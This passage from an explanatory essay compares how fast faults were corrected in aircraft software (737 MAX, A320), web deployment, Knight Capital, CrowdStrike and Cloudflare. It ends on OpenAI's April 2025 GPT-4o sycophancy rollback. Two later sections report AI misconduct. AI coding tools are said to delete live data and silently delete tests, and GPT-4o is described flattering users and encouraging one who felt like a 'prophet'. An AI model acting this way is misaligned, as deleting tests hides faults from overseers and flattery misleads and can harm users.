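Airlines in the United States then waited 20 months for permission to fly the MAX again. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) covers seven safety issues and the end of the grounding on 18 November 2020. In the new software, MCAS compares the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also changed the software so that the aircraft's two flight-control computers check each other. The FAA required simulator training for pilots, which Boeing had designed the MAX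 to avoid.

Detecting and explaining the fault had taken ten days from the flight out of Denpasar, or six years if the 2012 simulator test counts as the first sign. The correction lag was about four and a half months to the US grounding and just over two years to the approval of new software. Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019, seven months after the second crash, when MCAS was already known to be dangerous.

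MCAS was difficult to remove because every MAX in airline service had it, so airlines had no earlier approved version to reinstall. The FAA could ground the whole fleet, at great cost to Boeing and the airlines, or rely on pilots to handle the fault. Officials who believed better software was only months away had a strong incentive to rely on pilots.

The FAA had accepted an incomplete remedy before, with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. On 12 June 1972 a rear cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, because its latches had not closed fully. As air rushed out of the hold, part of the cabin floor above collapsed and damaged the control cables running through it. The crew managed to land, and all 67 people on board survived. The NTSB recommended a lock that would not close unless the latches were secure, and vents to equalise the pressure above and below the floor.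 The FAA ordered neither, and agreed informally that the manufacturer would ask airlines to make smaller changes, including a small window through which ground staff could check the lock. On 3 March 1974 the same type of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Factory records wrongly showed that workers had strengthened the lock on that aircraft. The remedy again relied on people to make up for a design fault, this time baggage handlers instead of pilots.

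### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

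JetBlue's technical staff traced the movement to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control its pitch and roll. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported this on 5 November. Investigators sent the intact computers to their manufacturer, Thales, in France.

On 28 November Airbus warned airlines about L104, the software version in some of these computers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. From 29 November, airlines under EASA's rules had to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight. Airlines could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, explains the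 urgency. In the worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevator, the control surface that raises and lowers the nose, could put more force on the aircraft than its structure could bear.

The order came during the busiest travel weekend of the year in the United States. About 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air when Airbus sent its warning, according to CTV News' *Europe’s Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change.

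Most aircraft needed only a software change. Mechanics could load L103+ into newer ELACs, but some older units did not accept software this way, so airlines had to replace the computer. The National (2025) reported that this might affect hundreds of jets and keep them out of service for weeks. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, gave a figure of about 1,000. These forecasts seem to have been too pessimistic, since fewer than 100 aircraft were left to modify after three days. Either fewer jets needed new computers or airlines obtained them faster than expected.

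The work was also cheap. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the change. The agency estimated three hours of labour, or $255, per aircraft, which comes to about $140,000 in total. The estimate excludes new parts, for which the agency had no reliable figures, and the cost of delayed and cancelled flights.

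### What caused the A320's nose to drop

Airbus (2025) said intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Radiation reaches every airliner, so this does not explain why one version of the software was more vulnerable than another. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, offers a possible answer. A single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory, or the reverse. Designers protect against this, for example by having three computers do the same calculation and accepting the result that at least two agree on, or by having the software keep three copies of every critical value so that it can repair a damaged one. Daniels, who helped write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection. He admits this is a guess, because Airbus had released no further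 details by May 2026.

Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales dispute the radiation explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Their lawyers note that French investigators mentioned a switch from one ELAC to another and not radiation. This is weak evidence against the radiation explanation, because the French notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, only relays preliminary information from the US authorities about the circumstances in which the nose dropped. Corrupted data could also have been involved in the switch. The passengers also allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault across its fleet. If they are right, and the same fault caused this descent, the airline had missed precursors and the detection lag was longer than four weeks.

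Airlines could return to L103+ without waiting for answers to these questions. They had used it before, so strong suspicion of L104 was enough to justify going back. In July 2026, long after the correction was in place, EASA still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

### Why the A320 correction was faster

The FAA issued its first directive on the MAX much sooner after the Lion Air crash than regulators issued theirs on the A320 after the JetBlue incident. The table shows the number of days from each event.

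| | Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| First crash or incident | 29 October 2018, 189 deaths | 30 October 2025, 22 minor injuries |
| Emergency directive | Day 9 | Day 29 |
| What regulators required | New instructions for pilots | Previous software version before the next flight |
| End of passenger flights with the faulty software | Day 135 (US grounding) | Day 30 |
| Return to service with acceptable software | From day 751 | Nearly all aircraft by day 32 |
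| Later deaths from the fault | 157 | None |

The existence of L103+ explains most of the difference. Boeing had to design new software, test it and persuade regulators that it was safe. Its officials estimated six weeks, but the work took two years as the FAA examined the aircraft more thoroughly. Airbus could skip all of this because regulators had already approved L103+. Airlines that went back to it lost whatever improvements L104 contained, but they had managed without those before.

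Having an older software version to return to also made the A320 decision easier. Grounding the MAX meant taking it out of service for an unknown period, so Boeing and the FAA had a reason to hope that pilots would cope. Restoring the older version took only a few hours on most A320s. Memories of the MAX may also have made regulators more cautious, but this effect is hard to separate from how much less disruptive caution was for the A320.

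Aviation's usual procedures for spreading a correction also helped. The FAA could act on the same day as EASA because it adopted most of the European directive by reference instead of writing its own requirements. It also skipped the usual public consultation, as US law allows when waiting would be dangerous.

Still, four weeks is a long time for a fleet of this size. If 6,000 aircraft each made five flights a day, they made about 870,000 flights between the JetBlue incident and the directives. At the same rate, the much smaller MAX fleet made about 200,000 between its two crashes. The A320s therefore made roughly four times as many flights in less than a quarter of the time, so fast correction alone cannot explain why nobody died. The A320 fault seems to have caused dangerous movements much less often, and the one on the JetBlue flight was mild enough for the autopilot to correct. If the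 A320 fault had been as dangerous as the one in the MAX, taking a month to correct it could easily have been too slow.

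## Continuous deployment at Facebook and Google

Airlines could correct the A320 within days because they still had an approved earlier version of its software. Large web companies try to make every change reversible in the same way. Their programs run on their own servers, so they can replace a faulty version without asking users to do anything, and the previous version is usually only hours or days old. They also release each small change as soon as it is ready, a practice engineers call continuous deployment.

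Facebook was one of the first large companies to work this way. Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck (2013), in *Development and Deployment at Facebook*, describe its methods when the site had more than a billion monthly users and engineers submitted up to 500 changes a day. New versions of the Linux operating system, by comparison, came out every two or three months. (Frachtenberg and Beck worked at Facebook, so this is partly the company's own account.)

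### From one programmer's desk to every user

At Facebook in 2013, an engineer wrote and tested each change, and a colleague then had to review every line. On Sunday afternoon the release team gathered thousands of these changes into a new version of the program and ran tens of thousands of automated tests to check that whatever had worked before still worked. Facebook's employees used the new version. On Tuesday afternoon engineers installed it on internal servers for a last check, and then on a few thousand machines that served about 1% of users. If no alarms went off, they sent it to all the other servers, which took about 20 minutes. Smaller batches went out twice a day on other working days. Everyone who had contributed to a release had to be online while it went out, in case their change caused trouble.

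By 2016 the weekly release contained as many as 10,000 changes, too many to coordinate by hand. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes the system that replaced it, which the company finished introducing in April 2017. With the new system, engineers released tens to hundreds of changes every few hours, first to employees, then to 2% of the live site and then to the rest. Facebook also introduced the system in stages over about a year, starting with half of its employees, then 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the site's traffic.

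Companies take these precautions because tests cannot find every bug. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) reports that releases have caused so many outages at Google that the company assumes any new release may contain a bug.

A staged release limits the damage from a bug, but it can make the bug harder to see. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If engineers send it 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which may look like normal variation. So they compare users on the new version with a control group on the old one. The fault is then obvious, because the error rate is 20% on the new version and close to zero in the control group. Comparing error rates before and after the release works less well, because people use the service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

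Engineers also have to decide what to measure and for how long. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial in the middle of the night would miss them. But a company that releases 20 times a day cannot run each trial for a whole day. Google recommends perhaps a dozen measurements at most. With too many, false alarms become common and engineers start to ignore them.

*Canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's automated comparison checks only whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the old one, not whether the service is healthy. Each of a series of small deteriorations can therefore pass. Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, give a hypothetical example in which each change uses an extra 0.05% of processor capacity. Nobody would stop a release over that, but 100 such changes a week would add 260% in a year. Other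 faults produce no errors. Feitelson and colleagues note that a bug that made Facebook rank some news stories too high would be easy to miss. Facebook looked for such problems partly by analysing what people wrote on Twitter.

### Undoing a change

When a release goes wrong, engineers can restore the previous version of the whole program. Facebook's engineers rarely did this in 2013, because they could usually remove the one change at fault and keep the others.

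Engineers could often turn off a faulty feature even more quickly, without a new release, because Facebook put many new features behind switches controlled by a tool called Gatekeeper. The program on the servers contained both the old code and the new, and checked a setting to decide which to run for each user. When an engineer changed the setting, the servers went back to running the old code. Engineers could also turn a feature on for one country or age group, or install it everywhere with its visible parts switched off. Before introducing its chat service, Facebook released a hidden version that sent dummy messages to test whether the servers would cope.

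Some changes are much harder to reverse, such as moving data to a new kind of storage. Facebook's engineers did this gradually. They changed the program to save new data in both the old store and the new one, copied the existing data across, and compared what the two stores returned. They relied on the new store only when the results matched, and they might keep the old one for a while in case of trouble. This took more work than a direct move, but the engineers could go back at almost every step.

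These methods work only if engineers can reach the machines running the faulty version. CrowdStrike could not easily do this in 2024, when its update stopped customers' computers from starting. The methods also cannot undo harm already done, and a leak that reached only 1% of Facebook's users would still affect more than ten million people.

### Why small changes are easier to diagnose

If a site breaks just after engineers release a single change, that change is the likely cause. If they release a thousand changes together, the cause could be any one of them or any of the 499,500 pairs, since two changes may be harmless separately but harmful together. If a change was written recently, its author is also more likely to remember how it works.

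OANDA, a currency-trading company with about 80 developers, could compare small releases with large ones. It updated its own trading system continuously but also supplied the system to several large banks that did not allow continuous updates. Each release to a bank contained thousands of changes. Savor and colleagues report that failures in these releases were much harder to trace, and that the developers resented repairing software they had already replaced elsewhere. Bugs that annoyed the banks' customers went uncorrected for months. The comparison is useful because the underlying software was the same, but it rests on the impressions of people who worked there, not on measurements.

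Frequent releases need not produce many successors per correction. If a company releases a new version every three hours, and its engineers notice a fault at once and remove it in 20 minutes, the figure is about 0.1, the same as for the aircraft manufacturer in the earlier example. But if nobody notices a fault for a month, about 240 newer versions will have gone out by then. Continuous deployment is therefore much better at dealing with faults that set off an alarm than with faults that people have to look for.

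### Serious failures as Facebook grew

Savor and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether a company can sustain continuous deployment as it grows. They studied Facebook from 2008 to 2014, using records of more than a million changes and over 4,750 failures that employees reported. In that time, Facebook's development staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold, while the amount of code each developer released stayed about the same.

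Facebook's staff graded each failure as critical, medium or low priority. The number of critical failures stayed almost constant regardless of how many changes the company released. On the study's trend lines, 10,000 more releases a month were associated with about four more critical failures a month, 13 more medium-priority failures and 61 more low-priority ones. Critical failures became much rarer per release, but their total harm may not have fallen, because Facebook had far more users by the end and each failure could affect more of them.

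From about January 2009 to July 2010, developers released more code than usual, and the number of urgent repairs rose. Efforts to improve quality then slowed the developers down for a while.

The study shows that Facebook kept serious failures under control while using continuous deployment. It cannot show that continuous deployment was the reason, because no similar company grew as quickly with traditional releases. Facebook also hired able engineers and assigned about 5% of them to release tools. The researchers, several of whom had worked at Facebook or OANDA, acknowledge that the two companies may not be typical. OANDA adds little to the figures on failures because it kept no database of them, so the researchers had to assume that a second release within 48 hours of the first repaired a critical fault.

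After several successful years of continuous deployment, however, a failure at OANDA cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds. Its automated tests had caught the bug before release, but they had produced so many false alarms that the developers ignored them. Managers first wanted to add a separate testing team and more layers of approval. The engineers persuaded them to improve the automated tests instead, and to require developers to consider the results before releasing anything.

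### Error budgets

Even with good tools, somebody has to decide how much risk to take. Developers want to release new features, while the engineers who keep a service running have reason to resist, since changes cause most problems. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of the company's incident reports from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of outages, changes to settings triggered 31%, and hardware triggered 2%.

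Google's *Embracing Risk* explains how the company settles this conflict. Managers choose a reliability target for each service, and the gap between that target and perfect reliability is the error budget, the amount of failure the service is allowed. Developers can release new versions until the budget runs out, and then they stop and work on reliability.

Suppose the target is 99.9%. The service may then be down for 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days. A half-hour outage uses about 70% of that budget. If a bad release makes only 20% of requests fail, and traffic is steady, the budget lasts 216 minutes, or 3.6 hours. If engineers first give the same release to 5% of users, the budget lasts three days, which gives them 20 times as long to notice the problem.

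*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a model policy for an imaginary online game. Once the team has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks, it stops all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. This gives developers a reason to test more carefully when the budget is low, because their own releases will stop if it runs out.

A company with an error budget commits to a response before it knows which release will be delayed. Boeing and the FAA had no such rule when they decided, under heavy commercial pressure, whether the 737 MAX should keep flying. But an error budget works only if someone has the authority to enforce it. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that one very bad day could use up a month's budget, and that stopping releases for a month may then be unacceptable in practice. It advises companies to at least slow down drastically. A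 team that keeps exceeding its budget can also choose a lower reliability target, which may be reasonable but makes the limit less strict than it looks.

The budget also treats all failed requests alike. Google gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the app keeps running. But if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be right to shut the app down completely, although the shutdown would use up far more of the budget than the leak.

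An error budget makes sense only when failures are tolerable. An airline with 1,000 flights a day and a target of completing 99.9% of them safely could lose an aircraft every day without exceeding its budget. Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* explains that the company can use error budgets because failures in most of its products do not directly put lives at risk, and it recommends a more conservative approach in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

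### Blameless postmortems

Software companies call their version of an accident report a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes it as a record of what happened, what caused it, how engineers responded and what they will do to prevent it from happening again. Teams usually write one after a long outage, any loss of data, or a failure that their monitoring did not catch. They may also write one when an engineer has had to roll back a release, even if users hardly noticed. Aviation investigators similarly examine serious incidents as well as accidents.

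Google calls its postmortems blameless because the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The company traces the idea to healthcare and aviation, and the reasoning is the same as for non-punitive reporting. In 2014 a Google engineer told a company meeting about a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer had rolled the release back immediately, and colleagues gave the engineer two bonuses and a round of applause.

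A postmortem, unlike an official accident investigation, comes from the organisation that had the failure. Senior engineers at Google review the first draft and then share the report widely within the company, but other companies with the same weakness may never see it. A regulator also cannot use it to order a correction everywhere, as the FAA can with an airworthiness directive. The Comet committee of 1954 showed the risk of having people with a stake in a product investigate its failure.

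An internal investigation does have the advantage that the people who find a problem can usually correct it. The NTSB could only complain when the FAA rejected its recommendations after the collision near Washington. Under Thurgood's model policy, a team must write a postmortem after any incident that uses more than 20% of its four-week error budget and give at least one of the resulting repairs the highest priority. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but offers no figures to support this.

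### Are fast teams also more stable?

DORA, a research group that has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It became known for four measures of how well teams release software: how often they release, how long a finished change takes to reach users, what share of releases need immediate repair, and how long it takes to recover from a failed release. Release frequency is closely related to the release interval, and recovery time to the correction lag.

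DORA's best-known finding was that the fastest teams were also more stable. According to *DORA 2025 faster but are we any better* (2025), the early reports changed industry opinion by showing that top teams could release hundreds of times a day and still have lower failure rates than others. The finding fits Facebook's experience, and the advantages of small changes help explain it.

The link between speed and stability is still a correlation between answers to a questionnaire. Skilled, well-funded teams may be both fast and stable without one causing the other, and a team that rarely breaks anything can safely release more often. A team with a low failure rate can also have many failures if it releases often. A team that releases once a month and fails 20% of the time has two or three failures a year, while one that releases 2,500 times a year and fails 2% of the time has 50. The second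 team is better off only if its failures are much smaller or much shorter, which is what small changes and quick rollbacks are supposed to ensure.

According to DX's *What the 2025 DORA Report means for your AI strategy* (2025), by 2025 DORA had stopped ranking teams from elite to low and had added a fifth measure, the share of releases that are unplanned and made because of an incident.

### What AI-written code has done to delivery

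In 2024 DORA found that teams using more AI coding tools had slower and less stable releases. According to the programming blog andygauge, a 25% increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 7.2% fall in stability and 1.5% fall in throughput, DORA's term for how quickly changes reach users.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July 2025, reversed one of the two results from a year earlier. Greater use of AI was now associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

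Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to the larger number of changes, which causes problems when a team lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. This can only be part of the explanation, because DORA measures instability as a share of releases. More releases would not raise that share unless each one also became more likely to fail, which could happen if reviewers had too much to read or if AI tools encouraged programmers to make larger changes.

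The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reported data. DORA's wording, quoted by RedMonk (2025), shows that it compares what people with similar traits and working conditions say about their teams. Heavier users of AI reported better code and more instability. Both could be true, but people may overrate code they produced with a tool they like.

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the company's own 2026 data on 22,000 developers. Incidents per code change had more than tripled, rising by 242.7%. The average change was 51.3% larger, the median time in review had increased more than fivefold, and 31% more changes went through without review. These figures are consistent with the idea that AI is weakening two of the practices that made continuous deployment safe, small changes and careful review. But Faros has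 a commercial interest in reporting such problems because it sells tools for managing software teams, and its data do not prove that AI caused the increase in incidents.

CircleCI, which sells a service for testing and releasing software, found a similar pattern in more than 28 million automated runs of its customers' tests and releases. According to daily.dev's summary, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. AI-generated code also broke more often and took longer to fix.

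Gene Kim, a software researcher who helped start the surveys behind DORA, has seen AI tools break working features, delete live data and silently delete tests. Deleting a test is especially harmful because it removes a way of detecting later faults. Kim is still enthusiastic about AI coding, and argues in the foreword to DORA's 2025 report that teams can use it safely if they also get feedback faster. The top teams in CircleCI's data may be doing this. The other teams' longer repair times suggest that they are correcting faults more slowly just as AI lets them write code faster. This problem could also affect AI companies that use these tools to speed up their own research.

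## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: failures that reversal did not contain

Rollbacks work well for Facebook and Google, but they did little to contain failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike. In 2012 Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of unwanted trading, and its engineers made the problem worse by going back to old code. In 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers already had it, and many had to be repaired by hand.

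### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a programme for small investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight's programmers wrote new router code so that the firm's customers could take part.

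The trouble came from a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's original order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the original order was filled. For the new programme, Knight reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. It meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the marker would activate only the new code.

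Knight installed the new code on a few servers a day from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Installing the code in stages gave little protection because the exchange's programme had not started and the servers were receiving no real orders that could have revealed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending new orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy.

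Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before it cost anything. Some customers had placed orders for trading before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., and from 8:01 a.m. these orders triggered 97 automatic e-mails to Knight staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were not designed as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed that limit in about a second. An automatic stop could have acted on the breach, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. The tool staff used to monitor positions did not display the limit.

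Knight's engineers then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Marked orders were still arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. The old code had been safe only as long as no order carried the marker. By contrast, when airlines reinstalled the earlier software on their A320s in 2025, the aircraft returned to conditions that software had already handled.

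The engineers would have done better to disconnect the router from the market, which they could have done without knowing the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Stopping a trading system also costs money, but Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute.

Even a perfect rollback would only have stopped further unwanted trades. It could not have undone the completed trades with other parties, which caused Knight's losses, or their effects on other investors. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and helped move the price by over 5%, so some investors paid more or received less than they would have otherwise, while others gained.

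When software has permanent effects, rolling it back quickly prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done. Knight's correction lag of 45 minutes would be very short in aviation, but it was far too long for a system making about 1,500 trades a second. Knight needed limits on how much the router could do before a person had time to react.

Knight had also learned too little from an earlier failure. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices on a live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Its staff changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure. It was the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. By then Knight's parent company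 had combined with another firm.

### Seventy-eight minutes at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that protects businesses' computers from hackers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious software that also loads early. A serious error there can crash the whole computer, and can crash it again on each restart before it can download a repair.

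CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how such an error reached customers. In February 2024 the company released a version of Falcon with a new way to detect certain attacks. Engineers had defined 21 items of information for it to check, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every test and early update accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out an update that required a particular value for that item. When Falcon tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed.

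The faulty program had by then been in use for nearly five months, but this was almost no evidence that it was safe, because none of that use had involved the missing item. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike acknowledges that it released the July update partly because it trusted its checks and the success of four previous updates of the same type.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update, but did little for those that had. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was much greater than that share suggests because many of the devices belonged to organisations that run essential services. Airlines stopped flights, and TechTarget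 reported that hospitals and government agencies also had problems that continued into the following week.

GeekWire reported that the recommended repair was to start each computer in safe mode, which loads only the basic components of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. By the afternoon of 29 July in California, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within normal week-to-week variation. Recovery therefore took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update.

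CrowdStrike's problem was different from Knight's. On most computers, the fault was easy to reverse by deleting one file. But the company normally sent repairs to Falcon over the internet, and these could not reach a computer that would not start, so someone had to fix each of those computers individually. Mechanics also had to correct the A320s one at a time, but there were only about 6,000 aircraft, and every airline already had mechanics and a record of where each one was.

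### Why the update skipped the staged release

CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon's program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither the stages nor this choice applied to the July update, because CrowdStrike classed it as "Rapid Response Content", a set of data specifying what the existing program should look for. The company sent such data to all customers at once to protect them against new attacks as soon as possible.

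A security company that spends a day on a trial may leave its customers open to attack for that day. But CrowdStrike had designed this update to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm. If the company had first sent it to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The distinction between code and data was also a poor guide to the danger, because new data can make a program run in a way that nobody has tested.

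CrowdStrike began making corrections the same day. By 27 July, engineers had added a check for mismatches between the expected and supplied items. They also changed Falcon to stop it reading past the end of its data, and planned to release this fix for all affected versions by 9 August. More importantly, the company began sending rapid updates to small groups first, with a waiting period before each wider release, and gave customers more control over when to accept them. This went further than Knight's response to its 2011 failure, because staged releases also limit the damage from faults other than a missing 21st item.

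### Cloudflare's configuration changes

Other companies had the same gap between how they treated program code and how they treated configuration, the settings and data that a program reads. In June 2025, nearly a year after the CrowdStrike failure, Google Cloud had a large outage. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had released new code region by region, but nothing in that release made the faulty part of the code run. Two weeks later, someone changed a policy setting that triggered the faulty code, and the new data, which contained blank fields by mistake, spread worldwide within seconds.

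Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. The company used a data file to help distinguish human visitors from automated programs, and sent a new copy to its whole network every few minutes. According to the company's postmortem (Cloudflare, 2025), a change to database permissions that day filled the file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded a size limit in the software that read it, so the software failed and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

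Cloudflare was rolling out the database change gradually, which for a while made the fault harder to understand. Every five minutes, its system produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database it used, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and needed a little over two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. They then restored an old copy in less than an hour. This easy rollback had been available all along, but they could not use it until they knew what to roll back. Most traffic was flowing again after three hours, and all services after five and a half.

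Seventeen days later, Cloudflare had another outage. Engineers were gradually rolling out a protection against a newly discovered security flaw when they found that an internal testing tool did not work with it. They turned the tool off through a system that sent changes to every server within seconds. They had never used the off-switch on this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Customers accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic lost service for about 25 minutes. In its December postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) admits that it was still working on changes planned after the November outage that would have helped.

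In *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published two weeks later, Cloudflare admits that it had not put configuration changes through the staged process it used for software. The plan also describes a milder form of CrowdStrike's problem. In both outages, Cloudflare's security systems blocked engineers from using tools they needed for the repair, and some of its internal systems depended on services that had failed. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used one of the failed services.

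Cloudflare had a third outage while this work was under way. On 20 February 2026, an automated clean-up job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers were using, and the disruption lasted six hours (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) notes that the job was part of an effort to make the network more reliable.

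By the spring of 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work it began after the first two outages. It now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If a program cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one where possible. The company also set up backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April. Cloudflare believes these changes would have prevented the November and December outages. That seems plausible, because a staged release would have exposed either fault on a small share of traffic.

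Cloudflare learned mainly from its own failures. It restored service in hours but took about five months to correct the weakness behind the outages. CrowdStrike had published its analysis more than a year before the November outage, but no regulator had the power to make other companies act on it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suggests another reason for the delay. Staged release of configuration takes a lot of work, slows development and brings benefits that nobody sees, so it may not be worthwhile for smaller companies.

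Staged releases also miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions. In July 2026 Microsoft updated the servers that direct traffic to its Microsoft 365 services, including e-mail. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its tests and ran worldwide for more than three months. But Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on less powerful machines, and the fault was worse on newer ones. On 12 November the servers failed under a combination of planned maintenance, extra traffic from Microsoft's Teams service and peak demand in North America, according to Microsoft (2026). As each server failed, its traffic moved to others and overloaded them, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive.

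Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said the company's usual rollback methods could not quickly remove a fault several months old. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour, and the outage lasted more than a day.

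## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Like the airlines with their A320s, OpenAI still had an earlier version to go back to, and it restored that version within four days. But that version was also too sycophantic, and people have since blamed ChatGPT for harms that developed over weeks or months of conversation.

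Many users noticed the fault at once. One told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it responded with enthusiastic encouragement (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted when announcing the update that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*). Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's second and longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

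| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete, and complaints soon follow |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and makes a temporary fix overnight |
| 28 April | The rollback begins |
| 29 April | The rollback reaches free users, then paying users; OpenAI publishes its first postmortem |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second postmortem |

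As a temporary fix, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Engineers can change these instructions quickly, but Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that a new prompt could not remove the flattery completely. Training had built it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

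### How users' ratings encouraged flattery

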